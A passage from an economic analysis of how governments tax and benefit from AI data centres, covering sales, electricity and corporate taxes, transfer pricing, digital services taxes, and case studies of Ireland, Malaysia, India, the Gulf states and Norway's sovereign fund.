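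Other estimates of b are much lower. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Data Center Tax Exemption Summary* (2025) reports that 30% of Georgia's data centres came because of the state's exemption. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 34 estimates for business incentives in general, and his central figure, according to Hill, is 12%. Data centres probably respond more to incentives than most businesses do because they buy so much equipment.

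Georgia's 30% seems a more reasonable guide than either extreme because it comes from a state audit of the same industry. At 30%, Virginia's local governments gain but the state loses more, for a combined loss of about $660 million on the investments of fiscal 2024 and 2025. The true loss may be larger, because the Department of Taxation assumes that existing jobs would be at risk without the exemption and counts taxes from jobs elsewhere in the economy.

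The sales tax exemption is hardest to defend for replacement servers, because a company that has built a data hall and connected it to the grid has a strong reason to refill it whether or not it pays the tax. Washington State has already ended its exemption for replacement servers. Its governor now wants to remove the rest of the exemption, according to *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost* (Robinson, 2026).

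Even a tax exemption that attracts a data centre may only move it from one state to another, which adds nothing to the country's revenue. Competition between countries may likewise move centres without adding to the countries' combined revenue. The strongest case for incentives is that a state that gave up its exemption alone could lose projects to the others.

### Virginia's electricity tax

In June 2026 Virginia adopted a tax on the electricity that data centres consume. The Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Spanberger Celebrates Record Education, Healthcare, & Housing Investments in Final Budget* (2026) describes the tax as the first of its kind and gives its expected revenue as $600 million a year. That would recover more than a third of the estimated $1.6 billion cost of the sales tax exemption in fiscal 2025, which remains in force.

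An electricity tax is hard to avoid because a meter records what the centre uses, and the company can't reduce the bill by reporting its profit elsewhere. Centres already in operation also pay it, and they can't easily leave. New projects can go to states without the tax, but other states are becoming less generous. In a presentation to Oregon officials, Harpel (2026) lists Ohio, Arizona and Illinois as examples of states that have suspended incentives or placed a moratorium on them.

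### Tax holidays abroad

National governments can also waive corporate income tax and import duties. The News Minute's *India is welcoming AI data centres aggressively*, an opinion article by the journalist Deepthi, describes incentives in India, Malaysia and Chile.

| Country | What the government waives | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| India | Income tax on foreign cloud companies | Until 2047 |
| Malaysia | Income tax on eligible projects | Ten years, under the Malaysia Digital programme |
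| Chile | Import duty on servers and other equipment | Projects of more than $5 million |

India's tax holiday covers the income that foreign cloud companies earn by serving customers around the world from Indian data centres. Under the February 2026 budget proposal, the foreign company would have to sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, whose profit would remain taxable. If the foreign company owns the Indian company that runs the data centre, the Indian company could report a profit of 15% of its costs, and the tax authorities would accept that figure without dispute.

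The three concessions differ greatly in value. Chile's standard import duty is 6%, and its trade agreements already remove the duty on many goods, so the exemption may cost the government little. Chile can also still tax the centre's profit. Malaysia's tax holiday is long enough to cover the profit from two successive sets of chips, if each lasts four or five years. India's lasts two decades and covers the part of the business where profits could be highest.

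State governments in India add their own incentives. Google plans to invest $15 billion in an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and the state of Andhra Pradesh has offered incentives worth nearly $2.6 billion, or 17% of the investment. The incentives include cheaper land and 15 years of subsidised electricity. A state minister spoke of nearly 200,000 jobs, but official project documents list 1,725 permanent operating jobs, which works out at about $1.5 million in incentives per job.

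### How a thin margin limits the tax

Even without a holiday, a host may collect little corporate tax from a foreign-owned centre. Companies in the same group have to set prices for what they sell each other, and these transfer prices determine how much profit each country can tax. The usual rule is that the price should match what unrelated companies would agree. A typical arrangement works as follows:

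1. A foreign cloud company sets up an affiliate in the host country to own and run the campus.
2. The parent agrees to buy all the computing and to cover the affiliate's costs, even if the chips sit idle.
3. The affiliate therefore takes little risk, and an unrelated company in its position would accept a small, steady profit. The two companies set the price at cost plus a fixed percentage.
4. The parent sells the computing to customers at the market price and keeps the difference.
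5. The host country taxes the affiliate's fixed margin, and the rest of the profit appears abroad.

The $10 billion campus from the earlier example has annual costs of $2,492 million, including depreciation, and its computing sells for $3,500 million. The next table is based on a 25% corporate tax and no interest payments. In the first column, the parent owns the chips and the affiliate owns only the building.

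| $ million a year | Affiliate owns building only, cost plus 15% | Affiliate owns everything, cost plus 5% | Affiliate owns everything, cost plus 15% | Locally owned operator, market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 617 | 2,492 | 2,492 | 2,492 |
| Revenue | 710 | 2,617 | 2,866 | 3,500 |
| Taxable profit | 93 | 125 | 374 | 1,008 |
| Corporate tax | 23 | 31 | 93 | 252 |

The locally owned operator pays almost three times as much tax as an affiliate with a 15% margin, and eight times as much as one with a 5% margin. Its shareholders also keep $756 million after tax, which stays in the country if they live there. In the first column, the host might be able to tax the parent's profit on the chips separately, but it would give up that right if it offered a tax holiday like India's.

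However, the extra tax comes from selling at the market price, which local ownership does not guarantee. A local company that leases its whole campus to Microsoft for a fixed fee may also earn a thin margin. A foreign-owned company that sold directly to customers at the market price would start with the same taxable profit of $1,008 million.

A foreign owner has other ways to reduce that profit. *What Do Communities Actually Get From a Data Center?*, a polimetrics blog post on sharing revenue with host communities, lists loans within the group, depreciation schedules and transfer pricing. If the parent lent its affiliate $7.5 billion at 8%, the affiliate would pay $600 million in interest a year, which would cut its taxable profit to $408 million and its tax to $102 million. Many countries limit interest deductions to 30% of earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, but here the limit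 would be $915 million, so the affiliate could still deduct all the interest.

The thin margin's one advantage for the host is that it doesn't depend on demand. If customers used the chips only 50% of the time, the locally owned operator's profit would fall to $8 million and its tax to $2 million. The foreign-owned affiliate with a 15% margin would still owe $93 million, as long as its parent honoured the contract. Below about 57% use, the affiliate would pay more corporate tax than the local operator.

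Property tax avoids the transfer pricing problem. At the highest Virginia rates, the campus would pay about $108 million a year on its machines, more than the corporate tax in any of the foreign-owned columns. For a host with foreign-owned centres, taxing the equipment may be more reliable than taxing the profit.

### Taxing AI sales to local customers

None of these taxes applies to an AI developer that sells to customers in a country where it has no operations. Tax treaties generally let a country tax a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a permanent establishment there, meaning a fixed place of business such as an office. A server at the company's disposal can count as one, but having customers in the country isn't enough. Hosting servers can therefore give a government the right to tax a foreign developer, but only on the profit connected with those servers.

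Many countries charge value-added tax on imported AI services. Most business customers can reclaim it, so the revenue comes mainly from consumers. The tax adds to the customer's bill and does not apply to the developer's profit.

A digital services tax is a charge on the revenue a large technology company earns from users in a country. Britain introduced one at 2% in 2020, covering search engines, social media and online marketplaces. France charges 3% on online advertising and platforms that connect users. An AI subscription doesn't clearly fall into these categories, so taxing it would probably require a change in the law. Companies may pass the charge on to customers, as Google did by adding 2% to advertisers' bills in Britain.

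With a 10% withholding tax, a bank that owed a foreign developer $100 million for a licence would send it $90 million and pay the other $10 million to its own tax authority. Treaties limit this tax in two ways:

- **The rate.** The model treaty of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives the right to tax royalties only to the recipient's country. The United Nations model lets the customer's country tax them too, up to a rate the two countries negotiate.
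- **The type of payment.** Royalties are payments for the right to use intellectual property. A customer who merely sends questions to a model is usually buying a service, which many treaties protect from withholding. In 2021 the United Nations added an article to its model that allows a tax on automated digital services, but it applies only where both countries adopt it.

The global minimum tax sets a minimum rate of 15% on the profit that large multinational groups report in each country, but it doesn't give customers' countries a new share of AI revenue. The host country can collect any shortfall through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent's country or other countries where the group operates may collect it under the original rules. In January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt groups with American parents from those two backup charges, but not from a host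 country's own top-up tax.

For an American cloud company, a foreign tax holiday is therefore worth more than it would have been under the original rules, unless the host adopts a top-up tax. Even with a top-up tax, the host may collect little from a data centre. The rules exclude profit equal to a percentage of payroll and physical assets, and that percentage will settle at 5%. The campus's machines and building have an average book value of about $5 billion, so the exclusion covers roughly $250 million of profit. An affiliate with a 15% margin and a complete tax holiday would owe a top-up of only $18 million. With a 5% margin, it would owe nothing.

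The US government has also opposed foreign taxes on its technology companies. It can impose tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, and it has used that law to investigate several countries' digital services taxes. India ended its 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025. That June, Canada dropped its digital services tax the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A small country that depends on exports to the United States might lose more from tariffs than it could collect from AI developers.

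Even a digital services tax that covered AI might not replace the tax lost when workers lose their jobs. Suppose the Dublin insurer from the earlier example had paid its 200 clerks €40,000 each, and the Irish government had collected 30% of their wages in tax, or €2.4 million a year. The government now loses that revenue. If the AI service costs €5 million, a 3% digital services tax on it would raise €150,000. The insurer's profit rises by €3 million, and a 15% corporate tax on that would raise €450,000. Until the clerks find other work, the government is €1.8 million a year worse off, not counting any unemployment benefits it pays them.

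## Country case studies: foreign-owned and locally owned data centres

Data centres use a larger share of electricity in Ireland than in almost any other country, and foreign companies own most of them. In Malaysia and India, local companies own some of the buildings. In the Gulf, state-linked companies own a much larger share.

| | Ireland | Malaysia | India | UAE and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
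| Who owns the buildings | Mostly foreign technology companies | Mostly foreign operators, some Malaysian landlords | Foreign cloud companies and Indian conglomerates, often jointly | State-linked companies and American cloud companies |
| Who owns the chips | Mostly foreign technology companies | Mostly foreign tenants | Mostly foreign cloud companies, some Indian ones | American cloud companies and state-linked companies |
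| Who buys the compute | Technology companies serving Europe | American and Chinese technology companies | Global cloud customers, AI developers, Indian businesses | American AI and cloud companies, local governments |
| Permanent jobs | About 3,300 in all centres | Roughly 6,000 expected in Johor | 1,725 listed for Google's largest project | Main announcements give capacity, not staff |
| Share of national electricity | 23% in 2025 | About 5% in 2024 | About 1% | One planned campus equals roughly a quarter of current UAE use |
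| Residents' income besides wages and taxes | Building firms' exports | Rent from some buildings | Part of the profit on some buildings | Any profit of the state-linked owners |

### Ireland: two reports and one job count

In June 2026 the Irish government published *The value of data centres to Ireland*, a report that the Department of Enterprise had commissioned from KPMG. It credits data centres with enabling 876,000 jobs, or 32% of national employment. Fearon, Bresnihan and Brodie (2026) reply in a Maynooth University working paper, *How we all pay for Big Tech*, that the benefits are exaggerated, and they call for a moratorium on new centres.

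The two reports roughly agree on how many people work in the centres. KPMG estimates that running them supported 8,316 jobs in 2024, of which 39%, or about 3,240, were direct. Fearon and colleagues put the number working in the centres at about 3,300. The rest of KPMG's 8,316 are jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on workers' household spending. Construction supported another 11,155 jobs, again including those at suppliers and those that depend on household spending.

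Even the 8,316 jobs add little to Ireland's national income. If each paid €70,000, close to the average industrial salary KPMG cites, they would pay about €580 million a year in total, less than 0.2% of that income. Some of those workers would have found similar jobs anyway.

Irish-owned building firms have made a more lasting gain, because they learned to build data centres at home and now build them across Europe. KPMG puts these exports at about €2.1 billion in 2024. Fearon and colleagues object that this is less than 1% of the computer services that foreign-owned companies export from Ireland. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of the foreign companies' export revenue never reaches Irish residents, while the builders' profits belong largely to Irish owners. But the builders' workers and materials may come from elsewhere, so €2.1 billion could overstate what Ireland earns.

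### How KPMG reaches 876,000 jobs

KPMG chose six sectors that depend heavily on data centres: information technology, finance, health, transport, retail and professional services. Partly by surveying customers, it estimated the share of each sector's core work that relies on data centres in Ireland, then counted that share of the sector's jobs and output towards its total. A supermarket that runs its tills and stock control through a Dublin data centre would add some of its jobs to the total.

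The estimate describes how much Irish business uses data centres. It doesn't measure how many jobs would disappear if the centres were somewhere else, since most businesses could use servers in another country. An editorial in The Irish Times (2026) called the attribution "absurd" for this reason. KPMG says its estimate is meant to illustrate scale "rather than precise attribution", and that its report is not a cost-benefit analysis.

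KPMG tries to identify the work that needs servers nearby. It counts 746,000 jobs in activities where customers use Irish data centres because delay matters to them. But a signal can travel from Dublin to London and back in roughly a hundredth of a second, which is fast enough for most office software, so these customers may still be able to use centres in other countries.

The figure of 94,000 jobs at risk if development stalls has a similar problem. KPMG assumes that the activities sensitive to delay would grow by 2% a year from 2024 to 2030 if data centre capacity kept up. Six years of 2% growth on 746,000 jobs would add 94,000. KPMG therefore seems to count all of that growth as lost if Ireland stops adding capacity, which assumes that no hospital or shop could expand using a server abroad.

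Ireland has a stronger case for hosting some data centres than others. KPMG argues that payment systems, emergency services and some regulated industries need data centres within the country. It assigns these tasks mainly to small colocation centres and to centres that companies run for themselves. Those two types account for 97 of Ireland's 1,543 megawatts of capacity, or about 6%. Hyperscale centres, which in KPMG's count include some very large leased ones, account for 88%. Ireland could therefore keep the centres it most needs while hosting only a fraction of its present capacity.

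KPMG's independence has also come into question. Documents released under freedom of information law show that officials asked for changes to a draft, according to The Irish Times' *‘Nothing underhanded’ in department’s changes to data centre report, says Burke* (2026). The draft and final versions differ on points including how to address local concerns about electricity and water. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, said his officials only wanted KPMG to keep to its terms of reference. Those terms are themselves a problem because they directed KPMG to study benefits much more closely than costs.

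### Electricity and household bills

Data centres in Ireland used 7,663 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the Central Statistics Office. This was 23% of the country's metered consumption, up from 5% in 2015. Data centres accounted for about 77% of the growth in Ireland's electricity use over those ten years.

Fearon and colleagues also give a share of 23%, but they put the amount at 9.4 terawatt-hours, well above the CSO's 7.7. Their amount would be 28% of the CSO's national total, so the CSO's amount is safer to use.

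One argument for the data centres is that they are Ireland's equivalent of heavy industry. Fearon and colleagues compare them with German car manufacturing, which employs about 400,000 people and used 12.9 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 31,000 jobs per terawatt-hour. Irish data centres provide about 430 jobs per terawatt-hour, based on the official consumption figure.

The comparison shows that Ireland can't justify the centres as a source of employment, but it doesn't show that they waste electricity. An aluminium smelter also employs few people for the power it uses. If a data centre pays the full cost of its power, including new lines and power stations, its small staff doesn't leave other customers worse off.

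It is harder to establish whether the centres pay the full cost. Lynch (2026), in *Do data centres pay their own way?*, has no doubt that they impose "massive costs" on the power system, but finds no straightforward answer on whether they cover them. CUSP's *The Cost of Data Centres*, an earlier study by Fearon for two environmental groups, estimates that data centres added €715 million to Irish households' electricity costs between 2015 and 2023, or about €360 per household. The most expensive power station needed in a given hour sets the wholesale price for all of them. Gas-fired stations are often the most expensive, and constant demand from data centres means they set the price more often.

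The estimate averages about €80 million a year, compared with perhaps €290 million in pay for the centres' 3,240 direct staff if they earn €90,000 each. But the people who pay are mostly not the people who gain. The estimate also comes from a model commissioned by opponents of gas, and it could change a good deal under different assumptions about which power stations would have run. The mechanism is plausible for Ireland because data centres are such a large part of a small grid. They are a much smaller part in most American states, so the finding that prices hardly rose there offers little reassurance about Ireland.

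### Why Irish GDP misleads

Ireland's GDP was €602 billion in 2025, but its modified national income was only €334 billion, according to CSO's *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results*. The difference comes in two steps:

1. Subtracting net income paid abroad, mostly the profits of foreign-owned companies, reduces €602 billion to €430 billion. This is gross national income.
2. The CSO then removes €96 billion that has little to do with Irish living standards. The largest item, at €69 billion, is depreciation on imported research services and intellectual property, such as patents that multinationals have moved to Irish subsidiaries. Another €16 billion is the income of companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland on paper, and €10 billion is depreciation on leased aircraft.

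GDP can therefore rise rapidly without residents receiving much of the increase. Between 2024 and 2025, GDP grew by €40 billion in current prices, while gross national income grew by less than €2 billion. A country that judged foreign-owned data centres by their contribution to GDP would also overstate how much its residents gain, though on a smaller scale.

Modified national income still overstates what residents receive from foreign-owned data centres. It excludes the foreign owner's profit, but that profit is calculated after depreciation, so the depreciation stays in national income. The CSO removes depreciation on patents and aircraft, but not on servers. In the $10 billion campus example, full foreign ownership adds $3,150 million to GDP and sends $1,008 million of profit abroad. The remaining $2,142 million would appear in modified national income, although residents receive only $100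 million. Most of the rest is depreciation on machines that foreigners own and will have to replace. Net national income subtracts all depreciation, so it better measures what residents gain from such a centre.

The Department of Finance sees a related problem with modified domestic demand, another measure designed to filter out multinationals. According to the Irish Examiner's *Employment boost from data centres 'relatively limited'*, the department warned that one industry with little connection to the labour market could heavily influence the figure. Domestic demand counts spending on servers without subtracting imports, so buying foreign chips can make the Irish economy appear to be booming. The department expects much of the equipment to be imported. It also expects the centres to export most of their output, because Ireland is a small market for AI and computer services.

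In the Maynooth paper, Fearon and colleagues calculate that the capital invested in data centres from 2019 to 2024 could have built nearly 50,000 homes. But foreign companies supplied most of that money and would not have spent it on Irish housing, which weakens the comparison. Data centres do compete with housing for builders and electricians. If Ireland had built fewer data centres, some of those workers could have built homes instead, if somebody else had paid for them.

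### Technology firms' tax and data centres' tax

Foreign-owned multinationals paid 87% of the €32.9 billion in corporation tax that Ireland collected in 2025, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026), a report by Revenue, the Irish tax authority. The total excludes a one-off payment that followed a European court ruling. The information and communication sector paid €7.0 billion.

Technology companies pay more corporation tax than the figure for the information and communication sector suggests. Cronin (2026), in *More concentration, more risk*, published by Ireland's Fiscal Council, estimates that two technology groups paid almost €11 billion in 2024. The whole sector paid about €6.2 billion that year. Both figures can be right because the tax authority classifies each subsidiary by its own activity. Cronin (2025) explains in *Why Corporation Tax Could Be Even More Concentrated Than You Think*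 that the finance arm of a technology or drug company counts as finance.

The data centres' own activity could produce only a small part of that €11 billion, even though large technology companies own many of them. KPMG estimates that operating the centres directly added about €700 million (57% of €1.23 billion) to the Irish economy in 2024. Even if all of that were taxable profit, with nothing going to wages, a 15% tax would raise only €105 million, about 1% of what the two groups paid. This limit is rough, because KPMG bases its estimate on the centres' spending, and their owners may report extra profit in Ireland.

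The other €10.9 billion or so in tax comes from selling software, devices and services around the world through Irish subsidiaries. Data centres account for some of this tax only if the companies would have left Ireland, or never come, without them. KPMG argues that a company with both a headquarters and data centres in Ireland is less likely to leave. The Irish Times replies that nobody has convincingly shown that the companies need their servers in the country, and that the tax rate is just as likely to attract the companies. Lynch calls the link between the centres and the technology sector's activity, "if any", the "elephant in the room".

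In 2018 Apple abandoned plans for an €850 million data centre at Athenry, in the west of Ireland, after years of planning disputes. It kept its European headquarters in Cork, where it employs thousands of people, and it serves European customers from a data centre in Denmark, among other places. The case is only a partial test, but it shows that at least one of the world's largest technology companies did not need servers in Ireland to earn profits there.

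National figures support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Corporation tax receipts almost doubled between 2021 and 2024 (Cronin 2026), while the economic contribution of building and running data centres fell from its 2020 peak of €3.2 billion to €2.2 billion. The fall was in construction, however. Existing centres were meanwhile filling up, and their electricity use rose by 74% between 2021 and 2024. A supporter could reasonably argue that the companies stayed because they still had room to expand.

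The best estimate is therefore that Ireland's data centres generate far less tax revenue than their owners pay. But if the government refused all new centres and a single large taxpayer left as a result, the loss could exceed all the revenue the centres bring in. That risk justifies some precaution, but it has nothing to do with a typical data centre, and a country without Ireland's corporate headquarters can't expect a similar benefit.

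### Malaysia: local landlords and foreign tenants

Malaysia's data centres have grown fastest in Johor, the state across the water from Singapore, which has little land and restricted new centres for several years. Most of the large operators are foreign. Microsoft announced a $2.2 billion investment in Malaysia in May 2024, Google announced $2 billion the same month, and Amazon Web Services plans to spend $6.2 billion by 2038. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a major tenant of foreign-owned colocation centres in Johor.

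Some of the landlords are Malaysian. In 2024, Sime Darby Property, a developer whose largest shareholders are savings funds run by a state investment company, agreed to build two data centres near Kuala Lumpur and lease them to a Google subsidiary. The 20-year leases are worth about RM7.6 billion in total, or RM380 million a year on average. Sime Darby Property owns the buildings and collects the rent, while Google supplies the machines and keeps the income from them. As with the building in the campus example, the local owners gain only if the rent exceeds what a warehouse or shopping centre on the same land would have earned for a similar risk.

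Local landlords also don't make a country less dependent on foreign technology companies. *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinationals, notes that the big American technology companies are the largest customers of Europe's colocation centres and major owners of data centres themselves. A new landlord often leases to one of them to earn back its investment quickly. A Malaysian landlord with a single large tenant has the same incentive, and it has little bargaining power when the lease ends if other halls are empty.

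YTL Power, a Malaysian utility group, has gone further than Sime Darby Property by renting out computing on Nvidia's chips as well as space in its buildings. Its shareholders can therefore earn the chip owner's profit, but they also bear the chip owner's risk. In December 2023 YTL announced a $4.3 billion partnership with Nvidia to build AI infrastructure at its data centre park in Johor. It has to buy from Nvidia again whenever the machines need replacing.

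Data centres are expected to create few jobs relative to the money invested. In 2025, officials in Johor put approved data centre investment at roughly $40 billion and expected it to create around 6,000 jobs, or almost $7 million per job. Approval is only permission to build, so neither figure measures what companies have delivered. Companies sometimes estimate far more jobs per dollar. Google said its $2 billion investment would support 26,500 jobs by 2030, or one for about every $75,000, which only makes sense if most of those jobs are outside the data centre. Amazon's estimate of 3,500 jobs a year also included jobs at other businesses.

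Data centres use a far smaller share of electricity in Malaysia than in Ireland, but their use is rising. Ember, an energy research group, estimated that Malaysian data centres used about 9 terawatt-hours in 2024, or roughly 5% of national consumption, and could use 68 terawatt-hours by 2030. That would be almost nine times what Ireland's data centres use today.

Malaysia's greatest weakness as an AI host is that the United States can restrict its supply of chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips going to Malaysia and many other countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. In July Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips, after concern that some were reaching China. US restrictions on overseas AI facilities in November 2026 have again made Chinese tenants a riskier source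 of income.

A restriction of this kind would affect local owners differently. Sime Darby Property would still be owed its rent, since its tenant is American. A landlord holding an empty hall for Chinese customers might find no tenant. YTL could keep using the chips it already had, but after four or five years it would need permission to buy competitive replacements. Owning the chips gives Malaysians a claim on more of the profit, but also exposes them more directly to US government decisions.

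### India: conglomerates beside foreign campuses

In India, domestic companies have taken equity in several of the largest projects. The arrangements announced in 2025 and early 2026 vary.

| Project | Who holds the equity | Who will use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI hub, Visakhapatnam, $15 billion | Google, with AdaniConneX and Airtel as infrastructure partners | Google and its cloud customers |
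| Digital Connexion, Visakhapatnam, $11 billion | Reliance, Canada's Brookfield and America's Digital Realty, in equal shares | Companies that lease space for AI computing |
| HyperVault, several sites | Tata Consultancy Services, with the American investor TPG as minority partner | OpenAI as first customer |
| Reliance's campus, Jamnagar | Reliance | Reliance's own AI services and Google's cloud |

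Even some data centre companies regarded as Indian are partly foreign-owned, so foreign investors share in their profits. AdaniConneX is half owned by the Indian conglomerate Adani and half by EdgeConneX, an American data centre company that belongs to a Swedish investment firm. India's Reliance owns only a third of Digital Connexion, and foreign investors hold some of Reliance's own shares.

Adani has said it may invest up to $5 billion in the Google project. Google will keep the cloud computing and AI business, so Adani's return will depend mainly on what Google pays for buildings and power. A large conglomerate can probably negotiate better terms than a small landlord, particularly if it also owns the power stations. Adani and Reliance both have large energy businesses, and could earn money from supplying a data centre's electricity even when the building earns only a normal return.

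Profits that stay in India do not necessarily reach displaced workers. The Ambani family owns about half of Reliance, and the Adani family controls its group. Both groups' profits count as Indian national income to the extent that their owners live in India. An Indian software tester who loses her job to AI receives none of this income unless she owns shares or the government taxes the profits and spends some of the money on her. In Wossnig's simulation, a resident owner of the AI model likewise kept income in the country but increased inequality.

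The 1,725 permanent jobs listed in official documents for Google's Visakhapatnam hub are more believable than the state minister's figure of nearly 200,000. Google plans about a gigawatt of capacity there, which would mean about 1.7 permanent jobs per megawatt, compared with 2.1 direct jobs per megawatt in Ireland. The minister's figure must include construction jobs and jobs at businesses he expected to follow.

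India also has companies that own AI chips. Yotta, part of the Hiranandani property group, has bought thousands of Nvidia processors and rents them out. The government's IndiaAI Mission pays part of the rent for researchers and start-ups that use chips from Yotta and other providers. By late 2025 the programme covered about 38,000 chips, at a subsidised price of roughly ₹65 (less than one dollar) an hour.

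Users of the subsidised computing gain from cheaper access whether or not the chips make a profit. However, Indian taxpayers must fund the subsidy, and a foreign cloud company could supply subsidised computing too. Local ownership matters here mainly if it makes the supply more secure, but the chips still come from Nvidia and a few other foreign designers.

Data centres use only about 1% of India's electricity. In a country of more than 1.4 billion people, even several gigawatt-scale campuses would not bring that share close to Ireland's. But they could have a large effect on a city such as Visakhapatnam, because its grid and water supply would have to serve them.

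### The Gulf: state owners and American customers

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia come closest to owning the whole data centre. In the Emirates, the Abu Dhabi AI group G42 is a founding owner of Khazna, the country's largest data centre company. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. The sovereign fund Mubadala owns shares in G42, and Microsoft bought a minority stake for $1.5 billion in 2024.

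Saudi Arabia's equivalent is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund launched in May 2025. The state oil company, Aramco, agreed that October to take a significant minority stake. Humain plans to own data centres, offer cloud services and develop AI models, and hopes to earn money from nearly every part of the AI industry except chip design.

American companies are the main customers. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle are due to operate. Khazna is due to provide another 200 megawatts for Microsoft. In Saudi Arabia, Humain has announced a 500-megawatt centre with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and joint projects with Amazon Web Services. Local governments and businesses will use some of the capacity, but these countries are too small to use gigawatts of it themselves.

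The owners depend on the United States for chips too. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, subject to security and reporting conditions. The department had earlier approved chips for Microsoft's own centres in the Emirates. G42 has also worked with the American chip company Cerebras, and Humain with AMD, but a second American supplier doesn't protect them against an American export ban.

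In return, the United States asked the United Arab Emirates to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those the Emirates hosts. The Emirates made that commitment, which a poorer country could not have offered, in an agreement announced in May 2025.

Both countries have developed their own models, including Abu Dhabi's Falcon and Jais families and Humain's ALLaM, which specialises in Arabic. These give local users an alternative, particularly in Arabic, and a state-owned developer could profit from licensing them if enough people paid. But many of the models are free to download, and the largest campuses are for companies that run their own American models. If Wossnig is right that the lasting profit goes to the developer of a leading model, it would go to OpenAI rather than to the Gulf owner of a data centre OpenAI uses.

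The financial results are hard to judge because the announcements gave megawatts, chip orders and planned spending but not expected returns. Around the start of 2025, the Emirati telecommunications group e& agreed to sell its 40% stake in Khazna for about $2.2 billion, which values the whole company at roughly $5.5 billion. Investors evidently expected Khazna to be profitable, but e&'s gain can't be calculated without knowing how much it had invested.

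Gulf owners have cheap capital, which Lokshin found lacking in most developing countries. They also have cheap energy and can build quickly. Their governments can wait years for a return, or accept a low one in exchange for influence with Washington, though citizens would still bear the cost of a low return.

Local owners also bear part of the physical risk. Amazon's shareholders bore at least part of the loss from the Iranian drone attacks of March 2026. Similar damage to a Khazna building would be a loss for Abu Dhabi.

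The planned campuses are very large for countries of this size. Stargate UAE is the first part of a five-gigawatt campus. If the whole campus ran constantly at full capacity, it would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a quarter of the electricity the Emirates now consumes.

### What four cases can show

Permanent employment looks similar under local and foreign ownership. KPMG cites more than €15 billion of data centre investment in Ireland, or about €4.6 million per direct job. Investment per job is almost $7 million in Johor and $8.7 million in Visakhapatnam, compared with $8 million at Meta's Nebraska campus. Newer centres cost more per job because AI chips are expensive. These figures are no evidence that a local owner would hire more technicians than a foreign one, and there is little reason to expect it, since the machines need the same maintenance.

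The cases also show that owning a data centre doesn't mean controlling it. Sime Darby Property, Adani and Khazna can own buildings that only a few foreign companies are able to fill. YTL, Yotta and Humain can own chips but can't make them. A local owner can still earn a good profit, but a tenant or a foreign government can take it away.

The cases can't show how much richer local ownership makes residents, because the countries differ in other ways too. The Gulf states have more local ownership than Ireland, but they also have oil wealth, cheap energy and governments that can direct national savings into a single industry. Ireland has low corporate taxes, access to the European market and decades of American investment. If Emiratis eventually earn more per megawatt than the Irish, any of these differences could be the reason. India and Malaysia differ from both in wages, grid capacity and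 relations with the United States and China.

Most of the locally owned AI projects are also too new to have replaced their chips even once, so a profitable first year would prove little. A fairer test would compare two similar data halls in Johor with the same kind of chips and tenants, one owned by YTL and the other by a foreign operator. Researchers would need each owner's revenue, borrowing costs and replacement spending over at least four or five years, and would have to trace who ultimately received the dividends.

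## Public funds and dividends: ways residents can own a share

A data centre's profit reaches residents only if they own shares themselves, or if a government that owns shares passes the money on. Norway and Alaska have decades of experience with the second route. Both started with oil money to invest, which most countries hoping to gain from AI don't have.

### From a company's profit to a resident's bank account

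A dividend is the part of a company's profit that it pays out to shareholders. A public fund's return also includes changes in the value of what the fund owns. Norway's sovereign fund made 2,115 billion kroner on its shares in 2025, before currency changes, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*. Of that, 277 billion came from dividends, 783 billion from selling shares at a profit, and 1,055 billion from a rise in the price of shares the fund still held.

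A cash payment to residents is government spending. To get from shares to cash, a government has to make four decisions:

1. how to pay for the shares, whether from resource income, taxes, borrowing or existing savings;
2. how much to withdraw from the fund each year;
3. whether to spend the withdrawal on public services, tax cuts or cash payments;
4. who receives the cash, if it chooses cash.

Who receives the fund's payments matters a great deal to displaced workers. Suppose a country of five million people has a €50 billion fund and withdraws 4% a year, or €2 billion. Dividing that equally among all residents would give each person €400, while dividing it among 100,000 displaced workers would give each of them €20,000.

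Replacing wages through a fund takes a lot of capital. The 200 Dublin clerks in the earlier example earned €8 million a year between them. At a withdrawal rate of 3%, a fund would need about €267 million to replace those wages permanently.

### Norway's shares in AI companies

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. Norges Bank Investment Management, the central bank's investment arm, runs the fund and invests all of it outside Norway, so the fund's returns don't depend on whether Norway hosts data centres.

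Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of all listed shares worldwide, and its largest holding is Nvidia (Skjeseth, 2026, *Norway $2.3 trillion fund posts best quarter since 2020*). At the end of June 2026 it held $65.2 billion of Nvidia shares, $38.3 billion of Microsoft and $33.5 billion of Amazon, according to a copy of an American regulatory filing (agent402.tools, 2026, *Norges Bank 13F holdings*). The Nvidia stake alone was worth more than $11,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people.

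Technology companies made up 32.2% of the fund's shares, or about 23% of the whole fund, though not all of them earn much from AI. The fund can't invest in private equity, so it couldn't buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic directly while they were private. It has an indirect interest in both through Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic.

| Period | Return in the fund's currency basket | Return in kroner |
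|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15.1% | 6.0% |
| January to March 2026 | −1.9% | about −6% |
| April to June 2026 | 11.5% | about 13% |
| July to September 2026 | −0.5% | about −3% |

The currency basket is a weighted mix of the currencies the fund invests in. The quarterly kroner figures are rough estimates based on the fund's reported gains and currency effects. They matter because the Norwegian government pays its teachers and nurses in kroner, and a stronger krone offset more than half of the 2025 return.

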